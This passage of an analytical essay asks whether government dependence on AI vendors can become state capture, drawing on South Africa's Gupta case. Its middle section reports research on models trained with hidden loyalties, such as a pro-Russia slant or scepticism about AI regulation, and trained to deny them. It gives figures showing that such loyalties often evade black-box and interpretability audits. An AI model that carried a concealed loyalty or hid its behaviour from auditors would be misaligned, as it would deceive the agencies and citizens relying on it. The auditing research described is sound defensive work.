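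The Gupta network needed a president, ministers, directors, executives and money launderers, and any of them might have talked. Building a secret loyalty into an AI model would take only people who can change its training and hide the change from their colleagues. Officials who used the model wouldn't have to know about the loyalty, so nobody would need to bribe or replace them. The same model could also serve hundreds of agencies.

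The beneficiary would still have to collect the gains. If the model favoured one supplier's bids, that supplier would win an unusual number of contracts, and investigators could find this in procurement records. If the supplier paid someone at the AI company for the favour, investigators could also look for the payment.

Forethought says the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and on governments using it in important institutions. That is true of a system that plans ahead, recognises when somebody is testing it and designs loyal successors. A model that only slants certain answers can be much less capable, and researchers have already built such models.

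### Experiments with planted secrets

Nobody has found a secret loyalty in a model in use, so researchers train models to have hidden behaviours and test whether auditors can detect them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 such models with 14 different behaviours, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another, which should worry an agency drafting rules for AI companies, was scepticism about AI regulation that appeared when a user discussed a specific law.

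The auditor was an AI model, and it investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. After each investigation it could make ten guesses, and it succeeded if any was right. With ordinary chat, which is all that many agencies have, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of investigations. The best tool, which used another model to write a wide range of test inputs, raised this to 58 percent.

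Tools that examine a model's internal workings raised an AI auditor's average success rate only from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the models that were easiest to audit. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the auditor did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the auditor sometimes followed false leads or saw the right clue without understanding it. They concluded that how a tool is set up for the auditor matters as much as the technique behind it, though this may change as AI auditors become more capable.

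The results were uneven, as with the models that argued against AI regulation. By chatting with one version, the auditor found the behaviour in only 1 of 16 attempts. One tool that reads the model's internals raised this to 8 and another to 14, but two tools that only send the model text reached 15.

Even the 58 percent may be too optimistic for an agency. The auditor knew that every model had a hidden behaviour, and it had ten guesses. An agency wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and it would have to avoid accusing an innocent vendor. The behaviours in the test also all came from brief extra training, which can leave traces that help an auditor.

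Human auditors did better in an earlier experiment, reported in the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden aim, which was to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers. Those three teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only question the model.

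In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested the danger more directly, using small models that favoured a particular politician in limited circumstances. Auditors who could only question the models could not reliably detect this bias without knowing which politician the models favoured, and mostly failed even when they knew. An AI system that checked the training data identified planted examples, though less precisely when they made up a smaller share of the data.

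Access therefore seems to help, but training data may be more useful to an auditor than the model's internals. An agency that negotiates audit rights, which Michigan lacked for its fraud system's decisions, should ask for an independent check of the data as well as the model. Vendors will resist, because the data are among their most valuable secrets. The vendor is best placed to check the data, but it isn't a reliable auditor if its chief executive is the suspect.

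### Staff and reputation

An AI company's employees are a serious obstacle to anyone who wants to plant a hidden loyalty in its models. Engineers prepare the training data, review changes to the code and test each new model, and one of them could go to a journalist. In South Africa, reporters found the evidence they had lacked for years on a single hard drive of emails. The company would also have records of who changed the training and when.

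Forethought replies that employees protect the public only as long as companies need them. If AI systems did the engineers' work and obeyed the chief executive, he could insert a secret loyalty without anyone else knowing. Forethought therefore recommends security measures that even senior executives can't override, and AI systems that refuse to insert secret loyalties. The objection about leaks still mostly holds at companies where people review the important steps, but it is weaker when reviewers mistake a small planted change for ordinary data.

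A company whose model secretly served someone else could also lose customers everywhere if this were discovered, and no single government contract is likely to be worth that risk. Even Anthropic's open dispute with the Pentagon brought questions from many of its business customers.

But this deters the company more than the individual. An employee working for a foreign government doesn't care much about next year's sales, and a chief executive who hopes to gain political power may accept the risk. Bain and McKinsey also had valuable reputations to lose, and their South African offices still took part. A vendor might even avoid most of the damage by calling the slant a training error, which would be hard to disprove without its internal records.

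### Checking one vendor's model with another's

An agency can test a model for slant without knowing any company's secrets by giving the same documents to models from rival companies. Someone with influence at only one company can't give a competitor's model the same slant. The US General Services Administration's internal chatbot, GSAi, already offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to FedScoop.

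The invented inspectorate could run every letter through both assistants. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss 0.4 percent of the warnings (0.05 × 0.08), or 8 of the 2,000, compared with 100 for A alone. The assistants would disagree about 244 of the rest, and staff would have to read those letters, along with any false alarms. If B misses every warning that A misses, the inspectorate will still miss 100.

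Officials can use disagreement between models to decide which documents to read, but it isn't evidence of a loyalty. The six models in the Harvard study gave the defence act safety scores from 19 to 55, and no one suspected manipulation. To look for favouritism, officials can change one detail at a time. For example, a procurement office could take 50 old bids, swap the companies' names and see whether the model's recommendations change. This works best when officials already suspect who benefits. The test could miss a loyalty that affects only rare cases if it includes none of them.

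Rival models can also have the same slant. They learn from much of the same public text, and their makers share some interests, such as avoiding expensive regulation. If every model played down the case for a strict AI law, comparing their answers would not reveal the slant. Products with different names may contain the same model. Microsoft's Copilot has included Claude, so an agency that used Copilot to check Claude's summaries might be using Claude for both.

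## Whether dependence on AI vendors can amount to state capture

Some researchers argue that an AI company can gain power over an agency through the agency's dependence on it, even without planting a hidden preference in its model. Others answer that a company with rivals and a published contract is just a supplier, even if leaving it would be expensive.

### Infrastructural capture

Späth and Molinero Junior make the first argument about the United States in *Infrastructural Capture* (2025). They wrote the paper for the Austrian Institute of International Affairs (oiip), in cooperation with Austria's defence ministry, and worry about how far Europe can rely on the US government.

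They separate privatisation, in which a government hands a task to a company, from state capture, in which a company gains power over decisions. In their account, privatisation can lead to capture through a loop. An agency gives a difficult task to a company with better technology and gradually becomes unable to do the task itself. This gives the company political leverage, which it uses to win more work. They present full capture as a risk if governments do nothing, not as something that has already happened.

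American companies have held great power before. In the early twentieth century United Fruit ran railways and ports across Central America, and oil companies supplied much of the information governments used to set energy policy. But the US government never needed United Fruit to run federal offices, whereas its intelligence agencies now keep data on Amazon's servers. AI deepens this dependence because a model also sorts and interprets the data. Späth and Molinero Junior think that private systems now shape what the state can know, decide and carry out, and that this gives the systems' owners a "quiet veto power" over large programmes.

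They most fear that officials will become locked into a vendor's way of thinking. Suppose a child protection office buys a system that sorts families into four risk levels. Five years later, the office uses those levels to train its staff, set its budgets and write its annual reports. If it switched to a supplier with a different scale, it couldn't compare new figures with old ones, and few staff would remember how to describe a family without the levels.

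This could well happen, but it is less new than the paper suggests. For decades American bank regulators relied on a few private credit rating agencies to judge which bonds were safe, and wrote the agencies' grades into their own rules. Many of those grades proved badly wrong in the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 Congress ordered regulators to remove them from the rules. Governments can therefore stop using a private company's categories, though in this case they did so only after a crisis.

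The weakest part of the loop is the step from dependence to political leverage. The paper's main example is Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, whose revenue from the Pentagon rose from about $200 million in 2022 to a projected $3 billion in 2025, while Musk's political influence grew. But SpaceX had cut the cost of launches to about an eleventh of the Space Shuttle's, and Musk spent nearly $300 million supporting Trump's 2024 campaign. Cheaper launches and campaign money could explain both increases even if dependence played no part.

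### Policy made by purchase

Goodwin and Salem focus more on how agencies make policy. When a federal agency writes a binding rule, it usually has to publish a draft, take comments from anyone and respond to the main objections. Career civil servants do most of this work. When the agency buys an AI system instead, some of the same choices become settings in a product, and the public never sees a draft.

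For example, suppose a benefits agency wants to investigate households with "unusual" spending. To do this by rule, it would have to define "unusual" and defend the definition, but if it buys a fraud detector, it can accept the vendor's default, which flags any household that spends 30 percent more than the neighbourhood average. Large families flagged by this threshold would complain only after they received letters about the investigation.

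Career officials can also object from inside. Goodwin and Salem recall that a civil servant's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to an impeachment. An agency that automates such an official's job loses someone who might notice and disclose misconduct.

Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory and classed 445 of them, about one in eight, as high-impact. In 2026 the government made it easier to dismiss people from some career policy posts, and the Supreme Court ended the protection against dismissal that heads of independent agencies had held since 1935. Caputo is more hopeful about the technology itself, because courts and Congress could use AI to examine records that are too long for their staff to read.

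Goodwin and Salem show how public checks could weaken, but vendors don't necessarily gain the power that officials lose. They themselves write that political appointees can easily dominate procurement. A minister who wants to avoid public comment may benefit more from weaker checks than the company that sells the software.

### The threat to leave

If an agency can't replace a supplier, the supplier can demand favours by threatening to stop supplying it. No official receives money, so investigators have no payment to trace. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the wider problem, in which a vendor can change what an army is able to decide in practice through its usage policies, its updates or the withdrawal of its service.

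The clearest public threat so far involved spacecraft. In June 2025, during a quarrel over a budget bill, Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would decommission Dragon, the capsule NASA mainly relied on to send astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours.

Musk's retreat suggests that carrying out such a threat also hurts the company that makes it. Suppose that losing a vendor would cost an agency $10 million in disruption and cost the vendor $4 million in lost business. The vendor demands a favour that would cost the agency $3 million. If the agency believes the threat, it saves $7 million by giving in. But once the agency has refused, the vendor can only lose by leaving, so the agency has good reason to doubt the threat and refuse.

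This changes if the vendor has 20 other public customers. If leaving one agency persuades each of the others to concede $500,000, the vendor gains $10 million and loses $4 million. A threat to leave is also believable when the company would rather lose the business, as was true of Anthropic when it refused to allow the Pentagon two uses of Claude.

Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service, is a supplier that limited a customer's choices without asking for anything in return. Späth and Molinero Junior write that Musk turned it off for certain Ukrainian military operations. Musk says that in the best-known case, near Crimea in 2022, the service was already off and he refused to switch it on. In both accounts, a private owner decided where an army could use the service.

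Under Hellman and colleagues' 2000 definition, a favour won by threat would count as influence rather than capture, because nobody made a private payment. Broader definitions could count it as capture, but one favour is much less than lasting control. A vendor would gain most from a threat by using it to obtain something permanent, such as a say in who checks its work.

### Competition, open models and coercion

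One argument against calling this capture is that the contracts are mostly disclosed and, as far as anyone has shown, lawful. The government announced its one-dollar deals in the press and publishes a list of its AI uses. The Guptas, by contrast, needed to hide their part in appointments and their share of the locomotive price.

Disclosure of AI use has gaps. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) describes how AI also enters public bodies through subscriptions, donations and purchases too cheap to trigger a review. And a list of uses doesn't include what an agency would have to pay to leave a vendor.

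Competition is a stronger objection. The Pentagon found three rivals to replace Claude, although it took seven months. Späth and Molinero Junior reply that using several cloud companies only spreads the risk among private firms. They are right that the government would still need the industry, whose members share some interests, but any one company would have much less leverage. In the example above, a second supplier might cut the cost of disruption from $10 million to $2 million. The agency would then refuse the $3 million favour even if it fully believed the threat.

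Not every public body has this choice, as the people whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed said of British councils.

Agencies can also use open-weight models, which they download and run on their own computers. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues that a government that holds a model's weights controls the model on its own terms, because no vendor can take it away. The paper is right that vendors can't do this, but its claim that open models perform as well as the best closed ones wasn't true in September 2026. The leading closed model then scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open model, which it ranked ahead of other open ones.

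An office that sorts letters may not need the best model, but it does need computers and someone to maintain the system. An agency that has tested an open model and knows it works can bargain better with its vendor, even if it never switches.

Governments can also coerce vendors. Grogan expects the state to act as the gatekeeper of AI, as it has with other strategic technologies, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic fits that expectation. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists other means of coercion, including fines, competition cases, compulsory audits, export controls and restrictions on electricity from public grids. The Pentagon will also own and control a satellite network it has commissioned from SpaceX.

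However, these powers protect the public only when the officials who hold them are willing to use them. South Africa had prosecutors and procurement laws throughout the Gupta years. If a vendor gained influence over who held these powers, the government's ability to coerce it would matter much less.

### Governments that gain from their vendors

Singh and Reuel think companies and states can each strengthen or weaken the other, and often do both, so it is a mistake to always treat them as opponents. In China, the AI company DeepSeek supplies models for government services and, according to press reports, for surveillance. It censors politically sensitive subjects as the law requires, and the government promotes it as a national success. In the United States, the Trump administration counted on AI companies for military and economic strength. It removed safety rules and backed Stargate, a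 plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres.

A government in this position may be content to depend on its vendors. It gives them contracts and light regulation, and in return it may be able to act without needing the people or institutions that could stop it. The danger would then be officials using vendors to escape outside checks, rather than vendors controlling officials.

Immigration enforcement fits both accounts. In April 2025 the US immigration agency ICE signed a $30 million contract with Palantir for ImmigrationOS, a platform that combines databases to speed up deportations. Späth and Molinero Junior see Palantir becoming indispensable. But the government also gains, because the work requires fewer officials and so fewer people who might refuse an unlawful order.

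Courts and Congress can still examine what ICE does, and working faster doesn't exempt the agency from the law. ICE would come closer to escaping the law if it used Palantir to do something it is legally barred from doing itself, or cited the company's trade secrets to avoid explaining a decision to a judge.

A contract that allows "any lawful use" stops an AI vendor from dictating to an agency, but it also removes an obstacle for officials who stretch the law. Goodwin and Salem find it troubling that Anthropic's resolve, rather than a legal limit, kept the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons. An auditor independent of both the vendor and the minister would help guard against vendor control and abuse by officials.

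Governments can use vendors against other countries too. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) estimates that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind the most advanced AI. When American export controls cut off some models in 2026, businesses that used them through large cloud platforms also lost access. Exemptions then restored access for trusted partners. Washington could demand policy changes in exchange for such an exemption, which would be pressure from a foreign state rather than capture by a private network.

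Singh and Reuel offer a way to classify cases, with one example of each, but they don't measure how much power anyone gained. They say it is hard to tell whether companies weaken states on purpose, and that a government that welcomes a company's help with surveillance may later be unable to manage without it. So the same contract could strengthen a government at first and later make it dependent.

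### The nine features applied

The Commission drew its nine features of state capture from South Africa alone. In the book extract SowetanLIVE published, Paul Holden notes that the Commission didn't offer a general test for other places. He thinks its list could still serve as an early warning if the features appear together again.

The table applies the list to US federal agencies and their AI vendors in late 2026. "Present" means public evidence shows the feature, "unknown" means some evidence fits it but is inconclusive, and "absent" means no public evidence suggests it.

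| Feature | Mark | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Public power and money serve private, corrupt advantage | Absent | Vendors profit, but agencies get working products and nobody has shown a corrupt deal |
| 2. A network acts illegally and unethically | Absent | The main vendors are rivals, and no court has found an illegal network |
| 3. Improper influence over appointments and removals | Unknown | Trump chose a friend of Musk to run NASA, but nothing shows that Musk made the choice |
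| 4. Manipulated decision procedures | Unknown | Near-free offers let agencies adopt products quickly, but the government negotiated them openly |
| 5. Deliberately weakened oversight | Unknown | Vendors lobby for lighter rules and withhold test results, sometimes for ordinary commercial reasons |
| 6. Law enforcement and intelligence weakened at the top | Absent | No evidence links AI vendors to such an effort, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several |
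| 7. Support from powerful politicians | Present | The White House told agencies in 2025 to speed up their use of AI |
| 8. Professional firms disguise the scheme | Absent | Consultants install the products, but nobody has shown that they hide illicit gains |
| 9. Disinformation and propaganda | Unknown | Industry-funded election advertisements mostly avoid AI, but don't appear to cover up a scheme |

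The one "present" rating is weak evidence of state capture, because the White House gave its support in public and may simply think that AI is useful. It would be stronger evidence if there were a corrupt scheme for the White House to support.

The evidence on appointments is also mixed. Trump nominated Musk's friend Jared Isaacman to run NASA, withdrew the nomination in 2025 as he fell out with Musk, and renewed it later that year. This suggests the decision remained Trump's. The case also concerns rockets more than AI, though Musk owned companies in both fields.

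The four "absent" marks offer only limited reassurance. An outsider filling in the same table for Transnet in 2012 would have written "absent" or "unknown" in most rows, because the payment agreements were secret. But South African journalists could already connect several clues to one family, whereas the American clues involve different people, some of whom are political enemies. Musk's friend got the NASA job, OpenAI's president helped pay for the advertisements, and the White House wanted faster adoption for its own reasons.

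### Capture without illegality or intent

On this evidence, vendor dependence in federal agencies doesn't meet the Commission's definition, which requires a network that breaks the law. But Kaufmann holds that capture is often legal. If the definition didn't require illegality, the first two marks would change from "absent" to "unknown", because a vendor's lawful profits could also come from undue control.

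Microsoft's free security upgrades are a possible example of capture through dependence, since former employees said the company expected them to make it hard for agencies to switch vendors. But as far as anyone has shown, Microsoft gained only sales and did not control what the agencies decided. Companies also lobbied against the stricter text of New York's RAISE Act, but there is no evidence that the governor weakened it because her offices depended on their products.

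Dependence on an AI vendor can count as state capture if intent isn't required either. *Law Proofing the Future* quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó's broad definition of regulatory capture, in which special interests "affect state intervention in any of its forms", with no mention of intent or illegality. By that definition, Anthropic would be a captor because of its two conditions, and Michigan's unemployment software vendor would be one because of its errors. A patients' group that persuaded a ministry to pay for a new drug would arguably be one too.

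Späth and Molinero Junior also set intent aside, since they think the concentration of power matters whether companies seek it or the market produces it. This is reasonable from a citizen's point of view, because a woman who loses her benefits is no better off if the vendor meant well. But an investigator needs to know about intent because it affects the remedy. An agency can repair a faulty product without replacing its managers, but if the agency has been captured, it may need new ones before anyone will repair anything.

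### How a purchasing office could be captured

Suppose a state government's purchasing office awards $400 million a year in contracts for computer services. It starts using an AI vendor's model to score the bids, for a nominal price. Over three years, six of the eight people who used to score bids leave, and the office doesn't replace them. The vendor then raises its price to $3 million a year, although a rival would charge $2 million. The office pays because it can't switch before the next round of bids.

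The office now depends on the vendor, but the vendor hasn't captured it. The vendor gains $1 million a year from a high price that anyone can find in the budget. It can't safely decide who wins the contracts, because the state auditor picks 60 bids at random every year, has people score them by hand, and compares their scores with the model's.

In the fourth year, the head of purchasing retires. The vendor privately tells the governor that it will stop serving the state in the middle of budget season unless the next head is someone it trusts, and suggests one of its former employees. The governor appoints her. She cancels the auditor's sample to save money and accepts a yearly certificate from a firm that the vendor chooses and pays.

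The vendor then adjusts the scoring to favour a cloud company in which it owns a stake. That company's share of the contracts rises from 20 to 45 percent, or from $80 million to $180 million a year.

Dependence turns into capture when the vendor gains control over the audit. The vendor here gained it through an appointment, much as the Gupta network gained its hold on Transnet, and used it to direct public money for its own benefit. The customer's dependence made the vendor's threat effective, but couldn't have given the vendor this control while the auditor was still checking bids. The vendor doesn't need a secret loyalty in its model that could survive expert inspection, because nobody independent inspects the model any more.

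The sign is that the state auditor loses access to the bids and scores, and a firm paid by the vendor takes over the checking. Outsiders could see this in a budget or an official order before the contracts shift, without knowing about AI. The change could be innocent, since governments often cut audits to save money. An investigator would ask who suggested the new head, whether the auditor objected and who chose the new firm. The private threat would be hardest to prove, unless somebody wrote it down, as Bain's partners did with their plans for SARS.

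The rise to 45 percent is weaker evidence, because the cloud company may have started making better bids. The auditor could check this by asking people to score the old bids by hand. If their scores matched the model's, the contracts would look fair even though the audit arrangements were bad.

The governor could also be the captor, if he asked the vendor to favour companies owned by his donors and it agreed in order to keep its contract. He would need to remove the auditor for the same reason, and outsiders would see the same sign. A second supplier might have helped an honest governor refuse the vendor's demand, but it wouldn't stop a governor who wanted the scores changed.
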